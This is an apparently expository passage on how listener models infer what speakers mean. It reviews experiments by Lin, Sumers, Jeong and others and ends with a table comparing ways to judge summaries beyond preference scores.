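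These inferences get worse when the speaker's meaning is misinterpreted. In Lin and colleagues' model, the component that identifies which flight a message refers to was right 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the messages it got wrong, the full model's lead over the wording-only version, measured after six messages, grew from 2 points to 6.

Sumers and colleagues tested a different mistake. They asked 99 people to advise tourists on picking mushrooms, either by naming one to pick or by describing a feature, such as the value of green ones. People mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to others. A listener that takes an instruction as general advice will infer too much from it. The researchers measured how well different listener models would choose in future patches. A listener that took messages literally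 averaged 0.79, and two that assumed a fixed number of visits averaged 0.83 and 0.91. The best listener inferred the number of visits from the message and averaged 0.94. It slightly outperformed a listener given the true number, because people didn't behave exactly as the theory predicted.

A wrong model of the speaker was better than none in that experiment, but not always elsewhere. Sumers and colleagues cite earlier work by Milli and Dragan suggesting that it is safer not to assume a person is deliberately teaching. In a conversation experiment by Jeong and colleagues, an assistant relied on notes about a simulated user's goals and preferences. Training the notes only for accuracy at the end of the conversation lowered satisfaction by 0.30 on a ten-point scale, compared with having no notes, even though those notes scored 8.79 out of 10 for final accuracy. Errors earlier in the conversation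 had apparently misled the assistant. Jeong and colleagues' full method raised satisfaction by just 0.05, and GPT-4.1 supplied all the satisfaction ratings.

More recent work trains language models to make such inferences in ordinary text. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its own practice problems and compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. Average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning rose by 5.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.5 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training without the explicit comparison also helped, though less. The model graded its own practice answers, and its grades matched people's in only 80 of 100 checked cases.

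Such comparisons offer a way to find the alternative intentions that Nguyen doesn't specify. A model of what else the writer might have written, and why, could in principle fill in the other rows of the listener's table. It might show that summary A reads like an attempt to make the brother look bad.

### Which gaps they close

| What a preference score leaves open | Reasons and rubrics | Question-answering reader | Goals inferred from language |
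|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault lowered the score | Closed, if the reasons drive the verdict | Closed for omissions, and for false claims if someone asks about them | Open |
| How summaries of different posts compare | Closed only if each criterion has a fixed standard | Mostly closed | Open |
| What else a reader might infer about the writer's intention | Open | Open | Closed in principle |
| Which intention should be the target | The developer decides | The choice of questions decides | Partly closed |
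| Whether real readers would understand the text this way | Open | Open | Open |

The question-answering reader is the most useful addition for summaries, because a developer can check its answers against the source. But it is a language model, so it may find a fact that a hurried person would miss, or answer from what it already knows. The notes that the 2020 raters wrote before seeing each post are almost exactly the data needed to correct this. A model trained to predict those notes would estimate what people take from a summary, and a developer could compare its predictions with the post.
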